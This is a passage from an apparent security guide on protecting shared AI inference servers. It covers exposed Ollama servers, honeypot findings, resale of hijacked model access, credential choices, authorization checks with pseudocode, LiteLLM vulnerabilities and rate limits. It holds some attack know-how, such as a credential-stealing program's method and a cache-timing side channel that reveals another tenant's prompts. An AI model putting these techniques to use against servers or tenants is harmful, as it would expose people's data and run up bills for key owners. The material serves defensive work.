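| Delete a model | 109 | 28.4% |
| Copy a model | 80 | 20.8% |
| Show a model's details | 36 | 9.4% |
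| Create a model | 33 | 8.6% |
| Turn text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it | 10 | 2.6% |
| List the models in memory | 9 | 2.3% |
| Report the server's version | 9 | 2.3% |

The table is good evidence that many Ollama servers make no authentication check at all, but weak evidence about which operations their owners chose to protect. It does not show that strangers could delete models from 28 per cent of servers. Hou and colleagues state that they sent only read-only requests, yet deleting, copying and creating models all change the server, and the paper does not explain how they tested these operations without changing it. They interpret the low figures as signs that operators had locked some endpoints. That explanation does not fit the version endpoint well, because few operators would hide a version number and leave deletion open. Some of the variation may come from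 how the researchers wrote their requests. Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure for listing models as 70.6 per cent.

Hammouchi and Lenzini built a honeypot to study who comes looking for such servers. A honeypot is a decoy with no real users, so every visit is worth examining. Theirs imitated 14 AI services, including Ollama, vLLM and the interfaces of commercial providers. It replied with prepared answers and never ran a model or any code that a visitor sent.

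One such server ran for eight weeks between May and July 2026 without being advertised, and the first visitors arrived within hours. It recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most visitors only checked what the server offered. 71 per cent of the addresses sent a single request, and 64 per cent of requests were for the list of models or the opening page. Many addresses belonged to well-known scanning services.

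Attackers using three addresses sent 601 requests to the imitation of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, trying to make its connection-testing function run a program that collects credentials. The program searched for about 80 named secrets, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and the large cloud providers. It would have returned any it found inside an ordinary reply, so a company watching only for unusual outgoing connections would not have noticed the theft.

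Hammouchi and Lenzini's results show that the owner of an open server can't assume that nobody will find it. Their data cover one server over eight weeks, which is too little to establish how common such attacks are, and they don't claim otherwise.

### Why the counts of Ollama servers differ

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to about 175,000. Cisco reported the low figure, finding 1,139 servers through Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices. Hou and colleagues counted 155,423, near the top of the range.

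Much of the gap probably comes from the search method. Both teams counted servers already listed in an index, and no index covers the whole internet. Cisco looked mainly for Ollama's usual port and name, so it would have missed servers on other ports or behind a gateway that hides the name. It found more than 1,000 of its 1,139 servers in the first ten minutes, so the search may have run out of results it could retrieve long before it had found all the exposed servers.

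The totals also depend on what is counted. Hou and colleagues count services, and in their data a single domain name had 6,206 services on two internet addresses. Counting machines or owners would give a smaller number. Adding up every address seen over several months would give a larger one, because some machines change address and are counted twice. The date also affects the total, though Cisco doesn't give the day of its search. A total of 175,000 is only about 13 per cent higher than Hou and colleagues' figure, and a later date or a longer collection period could easily account for the difference.

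Reaching a server also doesn't guarantee being able to use it. When Cisco sent a trivial question to each of the 1,139 servers, 214 (19 per cent) replied with a working model. The rest accepted requests without authentication but had no model ready. Hou and colleagues' figure of 57 per cent for text generation counts responses, and they don't report whether each one contained a model's answer. Cisco's figure is therefore the better guide to how much free computing a stranger would find, though it comes from a much smaller search. The servers with no model ready still need protection, since a stranger might upload one.

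### Reselling other people's access

Some people who search for open servers appear to do so as a business. In January 2026 the security vendor Pillar Security reported a campaign it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine describes three stages. One set of machines searches for exposed AI services, using the same kinds of index that researchers use, and a second set tests whether the services work. A marketplace then sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price, while the owner of the server or key pays the full cost. The marketplace takes payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

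Pillar's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Attempts began within hours of a service appearing in an index. The targets included Ollama servers without authentication and customer chatbots without limits on use. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* reports that attackers also targeted development and staging systems. Operators tend to guard these systems less carefully.

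This account comes from a vendor whose customers pay it to counter the threat it describes. The honeypot study by Hammouchi and Lenzini independently supports the claim of rapid, automated searching, but not the claim of resale. They had prepared false credentials to see whether anyone would use them, and nobody did, but they had not yet planted any where thieves look. A honeypot can show that someone tested a server, but linking that test to a sale depends on Pillar's attribution, which is based partly on infrastructure shared between websites.

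Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* claims that requiring authentication eliminates opportunistic attacks from commercial operations of this kind. That is plausible for servers that currently require none, since a reseller can move on to an easier target. Authentication protects the insurer less if someone copies its key, because the gateway will accept the key from a thief just as it does from the insurer.

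### Choosing a credential

The theft problem depends heavily on what kind of credential the caller uses. Four kinds are common between programs.

| Credential | What it proves | How a thief gets it | How the operator cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender knows the secret | Copies it from code, a settings file, a log or an unencrypted request | Removes it from the gateway's list |
| Short-lived signed token | An identity service recently vouched for the caller | Copies a token in use, or the login that obtains new ones | Waits for it to expire, or keeps a list of cancelled tokens |
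| Client certificate | The sender holds the matching private key | Copies the private key from the caller's machine | Adds it to a revocation list, or lets a short-lived one expire |
| Workload identity | The platform recognises the running program | Runs code inside the program or on its machine | Removes the identity's permissions; some tokens may work until they expire |

An API key is the easiest credential to set up and to cancel, but the caller sends the whole secret with every request, so anyone who sees one request can use the key to send others. Encryption between the caller and the gateway therefore matters as much as the key. Hou and colleagues found that more than 40 per cent of the services in their study used plain HTTP, which is unencrypted.

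Ray's token is a key with extra disadvantages. The whole cluster shares one secret, so a log can't show which developer used it. Ray's guide to token authentication warns that the token never expires and that Ray stores it in plain text. To replace it, the operator must stop the cluster, restart it with a new token and give that token to every caller. The company in the example deployment can do better with little effort by giving each of the insurer's programs its own key, so that cancelling one leaves the others working.

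A signed token that expires limits how long a thief can use it. The caller proves its identity to an identity service, for example with a password or a certificate. The service then issues a token stating who the caller is, which server the token is for and when it expires, and signs it with a private key. The caller sends the token with each request. The gateway checks the signature with the matching public key, so it doesn't need to contact the identity service each time. It must also check the expiry time and the intended server, because a token that has expired or was issued for another server still has a valid signature. If a token lasts 15 minutes and a thief copies it after 5, the thief can use it for 10 more. A thief who also has the caller's login can get new tokens, so the expiry no longer limits their access.

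Certificates remove the need to send a secret. On an ordinary encrypted connection, the server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links a name to a public key. With mutual certificates, the caller does the same, signing some data from the start of the connection with its private key so that the server can check the signature. Someone who records the connection learns nothing that would let them make another. Issuing and renewing certificates for every machine is usually the main difficulty, though software can do much of it. Red Hat uses automatically managed certificates for connections within Ray clusters on its OpenShift AI platform.

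Certificates identify only the two ends of a connection. If the insurer's program connects to the gateway, and the gateway opens its own connection to the inference server, the server receives the gateway's certificate. The gateway then has to pass on the insurer's identity in a form that the server can trust.

With a workload identity, nobody has to store a long-lived secret. The platform that runs a program, such as a cloud service, can identify the program it started and issue it a short-lived credential on request. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, provides workload identities called service accounts, which Ray can use to control who may reach a cluster. But the platform generally can't distinguish a program's own code from an intruder's code running inside it. The credential collector that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured would have requested the machine's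 identity from the cloud platform and used it to open the company's stores of secrets.

In the example deployment, signed tokens suit the insurer and the law firm if their programs can handle them, and separate API keys are a reasonable second choice. Connections between the gateway and the inference server should use workload identities or mutual certificates, because the company controls both ends. Support engineers and administrators need individual logins with short-lived tokens, because a shared administrator key would be the most valuable secret in the deployment.

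### Refusing to start without authentication

A server that supports all of these credentials can still let everyone in if it fails open, meaning that it allows requests when its authentication check breaks or has no configuration. This weakness is CWE-636, Not Failing Securely. Unlike CWE-306, it applies to a server that has an authentication check but skips it when something goes wrong, so the fix is to change what happens on failure.

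In Ray 2.59, the command that starts a cluster's main machine turns on authentication by default if it finds a token. If it doesn't find one, it starts the cluster without authentication and logs a warning, which the operator may never read. A misplaced token file is therefore enough to remove the protection. If the operator has explicitly required authentication, a missing token causes an error instead.

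From version 2.61, Ray does not start if the token is missing. According to Ray's guide for that version, operators can still disable authentication, but only with an explicit setting on every machine and caller. If the settings disagree, the connection fails. When authentication is off, several of the cluster's interfaces also reject any request that carries a credential, so a caller who expects the cluster to check keys soon learns that it doesn't.

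A developer can build the same behaviour into an inference server:

1. Treat a missing authentication setting as "on".
2. Load the keys or certificates needed for the check, and stop with a clear error if they are missing, empty or unreadable.
3. Open the network port only after that step succeeds.
4. Require an explicit setting to turn authentication off, and accept connections only from the same machine while it is off.
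5. Put the check in front of every endpoint, so that a new endpoint gets it automatically, and name any exceptions, such as a simple health check.

The company can't make these changes to a supplier's server, but it can get much of the benefit in other ways. Its start-up script can check that a key exists before launching the server. If the server, like Ollama, has no authentication, the company can make it listen only on the loopback address and run the gateway on the same machine. Other machines can then reach the model only through the gateway.

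TorchServe, a model server from the PyTorch project, requires a token by default, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*. But PyTorch also documents that a command-line option can turn the check off even when the configuration file turns it on. A reviewer should therefore not rely on the file alone, because it can look correct on a server that accepts anyone. The safe default is also not enough reason to recommend TorchServe, because its developers no longer maintain it and plan no security fixes.

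The check can also fail while the server is running, for example when the gateway loses its connection to the database of keys. If the gateway then fails open, accepting every request unchecked, the insurer and the law firm can keep working, but an intruder can get in too. If it refuses everyone, a fault in one database stops the whole service. Some operators choose to fail open to avoid that, which might be defensible for a public page that gives opening hours but is a poor choice for a service that holds medical histories and can run up large bills. The gateway can reduce the disruption by remembering successful checks for a few minutes, though a cancelled key may keep working for that long.

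### What a valid identity leaves open

A correct authentication check identifies which customer a key belongs to. It can't prove that the customer sent the key, since people resell access, and it doesn't determine what the caller is allowed to do.

In Ray, a valid token lets a developer run any code on the cluster, and Ray's *Security* page warns that there are no access controls between developers who share a cluster. It recommends separate clusters for groups that must not see each other's work. The company in the example deployment could likewise run a separate server for each customer, but it would have to pay for a second set of chips. If the insurer and the law firm share a server, both will have valid credentials, and the server must still check whose conversations each may read.

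## Checking permissions on every request

After the server authenticates a request as coming from the insurer, it still has to check whether the insurer is allowed to take the requested action. The company has to write the rules for that check before anyone writes the code, because without them neither a developer nor a reviewer can tell a flaw from a permitted action.

### The permission table

The company uses role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles and roles to callers. The table shows the permissions of its four kinds of caller for each of the twelve operations. A ticket is an open support request from the customer who owns the object, assigned to the engineer who wants to see that object.

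| Operation | Anonymous | Customer | Support engineer | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | No | Main model, own adapters | Main model; adapters with a ticket | Main model |
| List models | No | Main model, own adapters | Yes | Yes |
| Read model details | No | Main model, own adapters | Yes | Yes |
| Upload a file | No | To own storage | No | No |
| Read a stored conversation | No | Own | With a ticket | No |
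| Start fine-tuning | No | No | No | At the owner's request |
| Download an adapter | No | Own | No | No |
| Load a model | No | No | No | Approved models |
| Delete a model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Change configuration | No | No | No | Yes |
| Create a key | No | No | No | Yes |
| Read usage logs | No | Own | With a ticket | Yes |

The answer is "No" for 27 of the 48 combinations. The company also needs an answer for requests that the table doesn't cover. Suppose an update to the inference server adds an operation that exports every stored conversation. Under default deny, the server refuses any request that no rule allows, so nobody can use the new operation until an administrator writes a rule allowing it. If the server instead allowed any request the table didn't cover, every customer could export everyone's conversations from the day of the update.

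MITRE recommends default deny for access control lists. Under default deny, the company will sometimes forget a rule and turn away a customer who should get in. That customer will complain, and an administrator can add the rule the same day. Customers rarely complain about having too much access, so a mistake that grants too much can last for years.

Some of these answers could reasonably differ at another company. Customers can't create keys here because a thief who copied one of the insurer's keys could use it to make another and keep access after the company cancelled the first. Administrators may load only approved models because a model file can contain harmful code. They may not read conversations because running the service doesn't require it. That rule prevents accidental or casual reading, but an administrator who can change the configuration could probably get around it, so the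 company should also log configuration changes and have a second person review them.

### From a missing check to a working one

A handler is the part of a server that carries out one operation. This pseudocode shows a handler that changes the configuration. The `authenticate` function identifies the caller, or rejects the request if the credential is missing or invalid.

```
change_configuration(request):
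    caller = authenticate(request)
    save_settings(request.settings)
```

The handler identifies the caller but never uses that identity, so any customer with a valid key can change the settings. This is CWE-862 because there is no authorisation check. Reviewers can look for the same pattern in real code.

The next version has a check, but an incorrect one:

```
change_configuration(request):
    caller = authenticate(request)
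    if request.role != "administrator":
        refuse()
    save_settings(request.settings)
```

The handler reads the role from the request, so the caller chooses it, which is an instance of CWE-863. MITRE attributes such mistakes to developers assuming that callers can't alter parts of a request such as headers and cookies. The handler would pass a casual test, because the company's own web page sends the correct role for each user and the server rejects customers' requests.

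The repaired handler takes the role from the company's records and looks it up in the permission table:

```
change_configuration(request):
    caller = authenticate(request)
    role = role_on_record(caller)
    if not table_allows(role, "change configuration"):
        refuse()
    save_settings(request.settings)
```

The function `table_allows` should return true only when it finds an entry that permits this role to perform this operation. It should return false if the role is unknown, the operation is missing or the table won't load. The check also has to come before `save_settings`, because reporting an error after the settings are saved doesn't undo the change.

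If developers copy these lines into each handler, they may leave them out of a new one. A safer design runs the role check in one shared piece of code before any handler starts and has each handler declare the name of its operation. If a handler declares no name, it matches no rule, so the server refuses every request for it.

### Two customers with the same role

The same approach looks sufficient for reading a stored conversation:

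```
read_conversation(request):
    caller = authenticate(request)
    role = role_on_record(caller)
    if not table_allows(role, "read a stored conversation"):
        refuse()
    return find_conversation(request.conversation_id)
```

The insurer and the law firm both have the customer role, which allows them to read stored conversations. The table limits customers to their own conversations ("Own"), but the code checks only the role, so the handler lets the insurer read any of the law firm's conversations if it supplies the conversation's number. Adding more roles would not help much unless the company created a separate role for each customer and that customer's objects, which would be an awkward way to record ownership.

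MITRE warns that role-based access control may not stop users from attacking others with the same role. It calls the rule that should separate these users "horizontal authorization" and covers the flaw in *CWE-639*. Security testers often report it as "insecure direct object reference" (IDOR) or "broken object level authorization" (BOLA). The terms overlap but aren't exact synonyms, and MITRE is still working out how they relate.

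The handler needs to compare the conversation's owner with the caller:

```
read_conversation(request):
    caller = authenticate(request)
    role = role_on_record(caller)
    if not table_allows(role, "read a stored conversation"):
        refuse()
    conversation = find_conversation(request.conversation_id)
    if conversation is missing:
        refuse()
    allowed = false
    if role == "customer":
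        allowed = (conversation.owner == tenant_on_record(caller))
    if role == "support engineer":
        allowed = has_ticket(caller, conversation.owner)
    if not allowed:
        refuse()
    return conversation
```

The handler initially sets `allowed` to false, so a role added later gets no access through it until a developer decides what to allow. The server must record the owner when it first stores the conversation, and take the owner from the authenticated caller's record. If it took the owner from the request, the insurer could save conversations under the law firm's name. The server should also give the same reply for a missing conversation as for a forbidden one, or the insurer could learn which conversation numbers exist.

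Reading a conversation requires an ownership check, and so do other operations. If a request to run the model names an adapter, the server has to confirm that the adapter belongs to the caller. When a customer requests a fine-tuning job, the server should check that the customer owns the file of examples named in the job. A request to list models has no single object to check, so the server must filter out the models the caller isn't allowed to access before sending the list.

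Two common substitutes for the ownership check are weaker. One is to show each customer only its own items. In MITRE's example, a web page lists only the current user's invoices, but the program behind it fetches any invoice whose number it receives. The other is to make identifiers hard to guess. This reduces the damage because an intruder can't count upwards to find them, but identifiers end up in logs, shared links and support emails, and anyone who obtains one can still use it.

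An authorised caller can also receive too much data in a reply. LiteLLM, the gateway that Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot imitated, had several endpoints that returned users' password hashes to any authenticated user. Its login also accepted a hash in place of the password. Permission to view a user's entry should not have covered every field in it. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, report that the project has since removed the hashes from all replies.

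### The gateway, the server or both

The company can put these checks in the gateway, in the programs behind it, or in both.

The gateway is the convenient place to check permissions. All ordinary requests pass through it, it has already identified the caller, and an administrator can change a rule once for every server behind it. It can easily block customers' requests to delete a model. Checking whether a caller owns a conversation is harder, because usually only the program that stores the conversations has a record of their owners.

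The gateway must also interpret each request exactly as the server will. MITRE's examples of CWE-863 include a platform that treated host names as case-sensitive, so its authorisation rule did not apply when the same name was capitalised differently. Default deny helps because the gateway rejects any spelling that no rule explicitly allows.

A check in the server or the conversation store, next to the object it protects, covers callers who arrive by any route. However, the server needs the original caller's identity, and a server from an outside supplier may not distinguish between customers. If the company runs several kinds of server, it has to build and maintain the check in each.

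The example deployment should divide most of the checks between the gateway, which checks the role against the operation, and the program that holds an object, which checks its owner. Both should check the role for loading or deleting a model, changing the configuration and creating a key, because ownership alone does not protect these operations and the company could lose the whole service through a mistake. Both programs should read the same table, because duplicate rules can become inconsistent over time.

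If only the gateway checks permissions, a caller can bypass the checks by connecting directly to the inference server. The company can prevent this by blocking connections from machines other than the gateway and requiring the gateway's certificate at the server. It also needs to look for less obvious routes, such as a debugging interface or a support tool that reads the database directly. A list of open network ports and of programs with a database login will reveal most of them.

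Hugging Face hosts applications as well as models. Each application appears on a Hugging Face page but also has its own web address, and a user's login on the main site doesn't carry over to that address. Without another check, anyone who guessed or obtained the address of a private application could open it. Hugging Face therefore creates a token when a permitted user opens the page, and requires that token at the application's own address.

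Even if callers can't bypass the gateway, its own broad access is still a problem. When the insurer requests a conversation, the gateway connects to the conversation store with its own credential. That credential has to work for every customer's conversations, so the store can't distinguish a proper request from one that the gateway should have refused. MITRE describes the same gap in a medical database that accepts only one database user, although only the patient and the patient's doctor should have access to each record. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy if a caller can get it to misuse its authority.

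One remedy is to give the gateway a separate credential for each tenant. If a faulty handler then requests the law firm's conversation while working for the insurer, the store rejects the request. An intruder who takes over the gateway would still have both credentials. If the gateway instead forwards each tenant's own signed token, the intruder can act only for tenants whose tokens pass through the gateway, and only until those tokens expire. The identity service has to issue these tokens for both the gateway and the store, since each should reject a token meant for another program.

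### The configuration flaw in LiteLLM

LiteLLM shows how much can depend on one missing role check. An organisation that uses it stores its AI providers' API keys in the gateway and gives its own users separate keys. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, every user has a global role and may also have a role in a particular team or organisation, which takes precedence there. Someone can therefore be an ordinary user overall and an administrator in one organisation.

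CVE-2026-35029 concerns the operation that changes the gateway's configuration. According to MITRE's CVE record, *LiteLLM affected by privilege escalation via unrestricted proxy configuration endpoint* (2026), versions before 1.83.0 did not enforce the administrator role on this operation. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company behind LiteLLM, give the same explanation. Like the first handler above, the operation required a valid key but did not check the key holder's role.

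A caller who could change the gateway's configuration could control which files it read, which login its administrators used and which code it loaded. An ordinary user could therefore read files on the server, take over an administrator's account and run programs of their choice. The security company Check Point published its account of the flaw on 13 October 2026. It found that even users with read-only access could reach these functions, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*.

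The repair requires the role `proxy_admin`, LiteLLM's name for an administrator of the whole gateway. According to Müller's *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*, the security firm SEC Consult contacted the project on 26 February 2026, and a test build with the repair came out on 1 April. CISA assessed the flaw on 6 April, the day the CVE record appeared. It listed no known exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total.

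Operators who couldn't upgrade had few options. The project's advisory, which OSV (2026) reproduces, offers no workaround in the settings and suggests restricting who receives keys. Red Hat suggests admitting only trusted machines. Both measures reduce how many people could misuse the operation, but the remaining users still have more power than their roles allow. A company with another proxy in front of LiteLLM could also block that one operation for everyone except its administrators' machines, which would come closer to replacing the missing check.

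The published labels differ. GitHub, which issued the record, labelled the flaw CWE-863. Red Hat added CWE-425, Direct Request, which is a child of CWE-862. Müller calls the check "incomplete" in one place and "missing" in another. CWE-862 fits better than CWE-863 under the questions used for the company's own review, because the program established who was calling and made no further check. CWE-425 is a reasonable narrower choice, since ordinary users could reach a restricted function just by addressing it. The repair is the same under all three labels, but anyone who counts flaws by GitHub's label will count this one as an incorrect check.

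Check Point also described CVE-2026-59823, a request-forgery flaw that let any user of the gateway make it send a provider request, including the provider's API key, to a server the user controlled. This is another example of the confused deputy, because the gateway used its access to the key on behalf of a user who had no right to see it. A gateway can prevent such leaks by sending each provider's key only to addresses an administrator has approved. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives the flaw a severity of 5.3 out of 10, against 8.7 for the configuration flaw. The lower score may understate the bills a thief can run up for the owner of the keys.

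According to the project and the CVE record, version 1.83.0 fixes the configuration flaw, but Infosecurity Magazine, reporting Check Point's findings, says that 1.83.9 fixes both flaws. Version 1.83.9 is the safer minimum for these two, but it is out of date. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) lists another request-forgery flaw in LiteLLM, published in September 2026, and recommends 1.88.6 or 1.96.2. Obsidian Security has described three more flaws, which let a low-privilege user become an administrator.

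Check Point advises organisations that may have had an intruder to replace the provider keys stored in LiteLLM. Any stolen keys would still work after an upgrade.

### Log tokens, reused names and public passwords

LiteLLM's flaw affected each organisation that ran it, but on a shared platform one wrong rule can affect every application at once. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, three platforms that host models. They read the documentation and the open-source parts, tested the platforms with a private application of their own, and then scanned 972,546 public applications collected between September 2024 and December 2025. Of these, 938,602 were on Hugging Face.

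Hugging Face showed the button for reading an application's running log only to the application's developer. But the program that issued access tokens gave any user a token for any public application, and that token opened the log. This is the same mistake as in MITRE's invoice example, where the web page enforces the rule but the program that supplies the data does not. The fix is to check that the caller is the developer before issuing a token for the log.

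Of the other two platforms, Replicate also left logs readable, but only to someone who had the random 26-character identifier of a particular task. Guessing an identifier is impractical, so the exposure was mostly limited to tasks whose identifiers developers had shared. ModelScope allowed only an application's administrators to read its logs, so it did not have the flaw.

Developers print things in logs without expecting strangers to read them. Gu and colleagues found prompts, tokens and passwords in the logs. They flagged 936 applications, about one in a thousand, whose developers had followed the platform's advice on storing secrets but might have leaked them through logs anyway. They confirmed many of these cases by hand, but not all. The count doesn't include every leak of users' prompts, so more applications could have private information in their logs. None of the platforms effectively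 removed secrets from logs, and Hugging Face masked only its own tokens.

Hugging Face's tokens could also remain valid after the right they granted had ended. A token lasted 24 hours and identified an application by its owner's account name and its own name. Hugging Face let people reuse the name of a deleted account. If someone deleted a private application and another person later created one with the same account and application names, an unexpired token for the old application gave access to the new one. The server checked only the token's signature and expiry, without consulting any record that could reveal the change of owner.

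The risk was limited because an attacker would have had to predict which names somebody was about to register, though the researchers point out that many organisations use the same name on GitHub and Hugging Face. The fault is best described as CWE-863, because the server made a check but compared the wrong thing. The platform can fix this by giving each application a permanent number that it never reuses, putting that number in the token, and comparing it with the current application's number on every request. The company in the example deployment should identify its customers the same way, so that if the insurer leaves and a new customer takes its account name, the new customer does not inherit the insurer's conversations.

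In other cases the developers were at fault. Some published an application that anyone could start and protected it with a password written in its code, which anyone could download and read. This is CWE-798, Use of Hard-coded Credentials. Gu and colleagues suggest that developers on Replicate did this to save money, because Replicate doesn't charge for a public application's start-up time. The proper solution would have been a private application with access for named users.

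Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the platforms and developers, and say the response was positive. Hugging Face paid them $2,369 in rewards. The payment suggests that Hugging Face accepted at least one of the reported flaws as real, but it doesn't show that Hugging Face has fixed them all.

### Access through a vendor

Sometimes it is not known which check failed. In April 2026, unauthorized people reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, through a vendor's environment. Several different faults could have allowed this.

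If the vendor's environment required no login, CWE-306 would fit. If it accepted any employee's login for a model meant for a few of them, the cause could be a missing check (CWE-862) or a bad setting (CWE-732). If the intruders used a permitted person's login, every check could have worked as designed. The route also doesn't show whether Anthropic or the vendor made the mistake. Like the copied adapter in the company's review, the case should have no CWE label until someone establishes which credential the intruders used and which rule should have stopped them.

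A company that gives a vendor access to its model can issue a separate credential to each of the vendor's employees, so that it can at least tell whose credential was used for each request. The gateway can then also limit access to named people.

### Caches that tenants share

Customers can also learn about each other through data that a server caches. Some of these leaks come from a missing permission check, but others occur even when every check is correct.

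Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, found a missing permission check in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The program can save the state of a conversation and restore it later, which avoids processing the whole conversation again. It checked that a client had a valid credential, but not that the client owned the saved state, so one client could restore another's conversation. This worked in all 200 of the researchers' trials.

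The fix is to store the owner with the saved state and check that the caller is the owner before restoring the state, as in the conversation handler. MITRE notes that authorisation flaws may arise when developers adapt a single-user program for several users. That plausibly explains the flaw here, since a single-user program does not need to record owners.

The shared prompt cache is harder to deal with. It speeds up prompts whose opening the server has already processed. The server can reuse that work because the numbers a model computes for each token depend only on the text up to that point, so prompts with the same opening produce the same numbers for it.

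Suppose the law firm's program begins each prompt with standard instructions followed by a client's name. If the insurer knows the instructions, it can send the same opening with a name it suspects. A faster answer suggests that someone has recently sent that opening, and with only two customers, it was probably the law firm. The insurer sends only its own prompt and receives only its own answer, so no permission check would stop it. The information leaks through the response time, a weakness that CWE lists as CWE-208, Observable Timing Discrepancy.

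Ibrahim and colleagues compared response times for cached and uncached prompts on four models, both on a single machine and over a long-distance connection with an average round trip of 78.4 milliseconds. The area under the curve (AUC) was 1.000 in every case. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cached prompt gets a faster response than a randomly chosen uncached one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that the two sets of times never overlapped. In a simulation, the difference remained visible when the network delay varied with a standard deviation of up to 100 milliseconds.

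These were controlled tests on consumer software. On a busy commercial server, requests also wait for the chips, which may hide the timing difference. An attacker also has to guess the text, which is easy for a name in a known template but close to impossible for a long, original paragraph. Sending a guess puts it in the cache, so repeating the test immediately may only detect the attacker's own prompt. The leak is therefore best suited to confirming a suspicion, but even that can reveal confidential information, such as the fact that someone is a law firm's client.

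The most direct remedy is to give each tenant a separate cache. The server then looks up saved results by tenant and prompt opening together:

```
shared cache:      look_up(prompt_opening)
separate caches:   look_up(tenant_on_record(caller), prompt_opening)
```

The tenant has to come from the company's records, for the same reason as the role. Each customer can still reuse the cache for its own repeated openings, but the server computes any text the two customers share once for each of them. With two customers, the extra computation is negligible. A provider with thousands of customers might share the cache only for instructions it wrote itself and that contain nothing private. Adding a random delay to each response is a poorer solution, because it slows everyone's answers and an attacker may be able to average the delay out by repeating the measurement.

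Caches of login results need the same care. An optional LiteLLM feature cached users' identities under the first 20 characters of their tokens, which different users' tokens can share. Dholakia and Jaffer report that one user could therefore inherit another's session, and that the project now uses a fingerprint of the whole token (CVE-2026-35030). A cached permission decision must likewise be specific to the caller, the operation and the object. If the server stored "customers may read conversation 5120" after the law firm opened its own conversation, the insurer could read it too.

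Separate caches still leave some customer data in a shared server's memory. Ibrahim and colleagues ran sessions for 12 tenants one after another in the same process, then searched its memory and recovered prompt text from 11 of them. Clearing selected parts of memory reduced the recovered text by about 69 per cent, but they still recovered some from 11 tenants. Another customer can't read that memory through an ordinary request, but an intruder who controls the server might be able to, so a customer with especially sensitive data has a good reason to pay for a separate server process.

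## Setting rate and spending limits

The insurer's faulty program sends the same prompt thousands of times a minute, and every request passes the permission checks. To keep these requests from slowing the law firm's, the gateway has to refuse some of them based on their number alone. It therefore needs a count of each caller's requests and a rule for when to start refusing them.

### The token bucket

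The token-bucket algorithm is a common rule for limiting request rates. Its "tokens" are permits to make a request, not the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, so calling them "permits" avoids confusion.

Each caller has a bucket that holds at most *b* permits. The gateway refills it at a fixed rate, *r*, until it is full. Each request uses up a permit, and the gateway refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. The gateway can work out the refill when the next request comes in:

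```
allow(bucket, cost):
    now = current_time()
    refill = r * (now - bucket.last_update)
    bucket.permits = min(b, bucket.permits + refill)
    bucket.last_update = now
    if bucket.permits < cost:
        return false
    bucket.permits = bucket.permits - cost
    return true
```

Under a simple request limit, each request uses one permit. A caller can make at most *b + rt* requests in any period of length *t*, because the bucket holds at most *b* permits at the start and the gateway adds at most *rt* during the period. The bucket size *b* limits the size of a sudden burst, and the refill rate *r* limits the long-run average.

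Suppose the insurer may send 60 requests a minute and its bucket holds 60. The first 60 requests from the faulty program succeed at once, and after that about one succeeds each second. A day has 1,440 minutes, so at most 60 + 60 × 1,440, or 86,460, requests can succeed in a day. If one person controlled 1,000 accounts with the same limit, the combined maximum would be 86,460,000.

A per-minute limit can therefore allow far more requests in a day than a caller needs. If the insurer normally sends 5,000 requests a day, the company may want a daily limit too. A second bucket that holds 10,000 permits and regains 10,000 a day would allow up to 20,000 requests on the first day, because it starts full. A counter that resets at midnight enforces an exact limit for each calendar day, but a caller can use two days' allowance in the minutes around midnight. This flaw is worse with short periods. A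 counter that allows 60 requests a minute will accept 120 within two seconds if the reset falls between the first 60 and the next 60, while the first bucket would accept 62.

Two mistakes in the code can defeat a correctly chosen limit. If the company runs four copies of the gateway and each keeps its own buckets, the insurer can get four times its allowance. If two requests read the last permit before either subtracts it, both succeed. The copies should share one store of buckets, and that store should check and subtract in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The gateway also needs a rule for when it can't reach the store, since failing open (letting requests through unchecked) would remove every limit.

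### Counting more than requests

Requests are a poor measure of how much work a model does. One of the insurer's prompts might be a single question, and another might contain a claim file of 100,000 tokens. A fine-tuning job is one request that can occupy the chips for hours. The company in the example deployment could set these limits for the insurer:

| What the gateway counts | Limit | What can happen without it |
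|---|---|---|
| Requests | 60 a minute | A program stuck in a loop floods the server |
| Tokens read and written | 100,000 a minute | A few enormous prompts occupy the chips |
| Requests in progress | 8 at once | Slow answers pile up and fill the server's memory |
| Fine-tuning jobs | 1 at once | Training leaves no chips for answering prompts |
| Money | $300 a day | A bug or a thief runs up a large bill |

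A missing request limit is an example of CWE-799 (improper control of interaction frequency), but CWE-770 (allocation of resources without limits or throttling) fits the other four better. A service can have one weakness without the other, so a reviewer who finds a limit of 60 requests a minute should still check how large each request can be.

Tokens are harder to count than requests because the gateway can't know the length of an answer in advance. If it waits for the answer before subtracting permits, a caller can start hundreds of long requests before the first one counts against the limit. The gateway can instead reserve the maximum and return what the caller doesn't use. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of up to 4,000, it subtracts 6,000 permits. If the answer is only 500 tokens long, it returns 3,500.

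A spending limit can cover operations with different prices, but it reacts slowly. A daily cap of $300 doesn't protect the law firm from a ten-minute flood of cheap requests, so the company also needs limits that react faster.

### Choosing whose requests to count

A limit also depends on which requests the gateway counts together.

| Counted by | Useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Containing one stolen key or one faulty program | A caller with ten keys gets ten allowances |
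| Account | Limiting one person or program across all its keys | One person may open many accounts |
| Organisation | Matching the limit to the contract and the bill | One faulty program can use up everyone's allowance |
| Network address | Limiting callers who have no valid key | Many people can share an address, and one person can use many |

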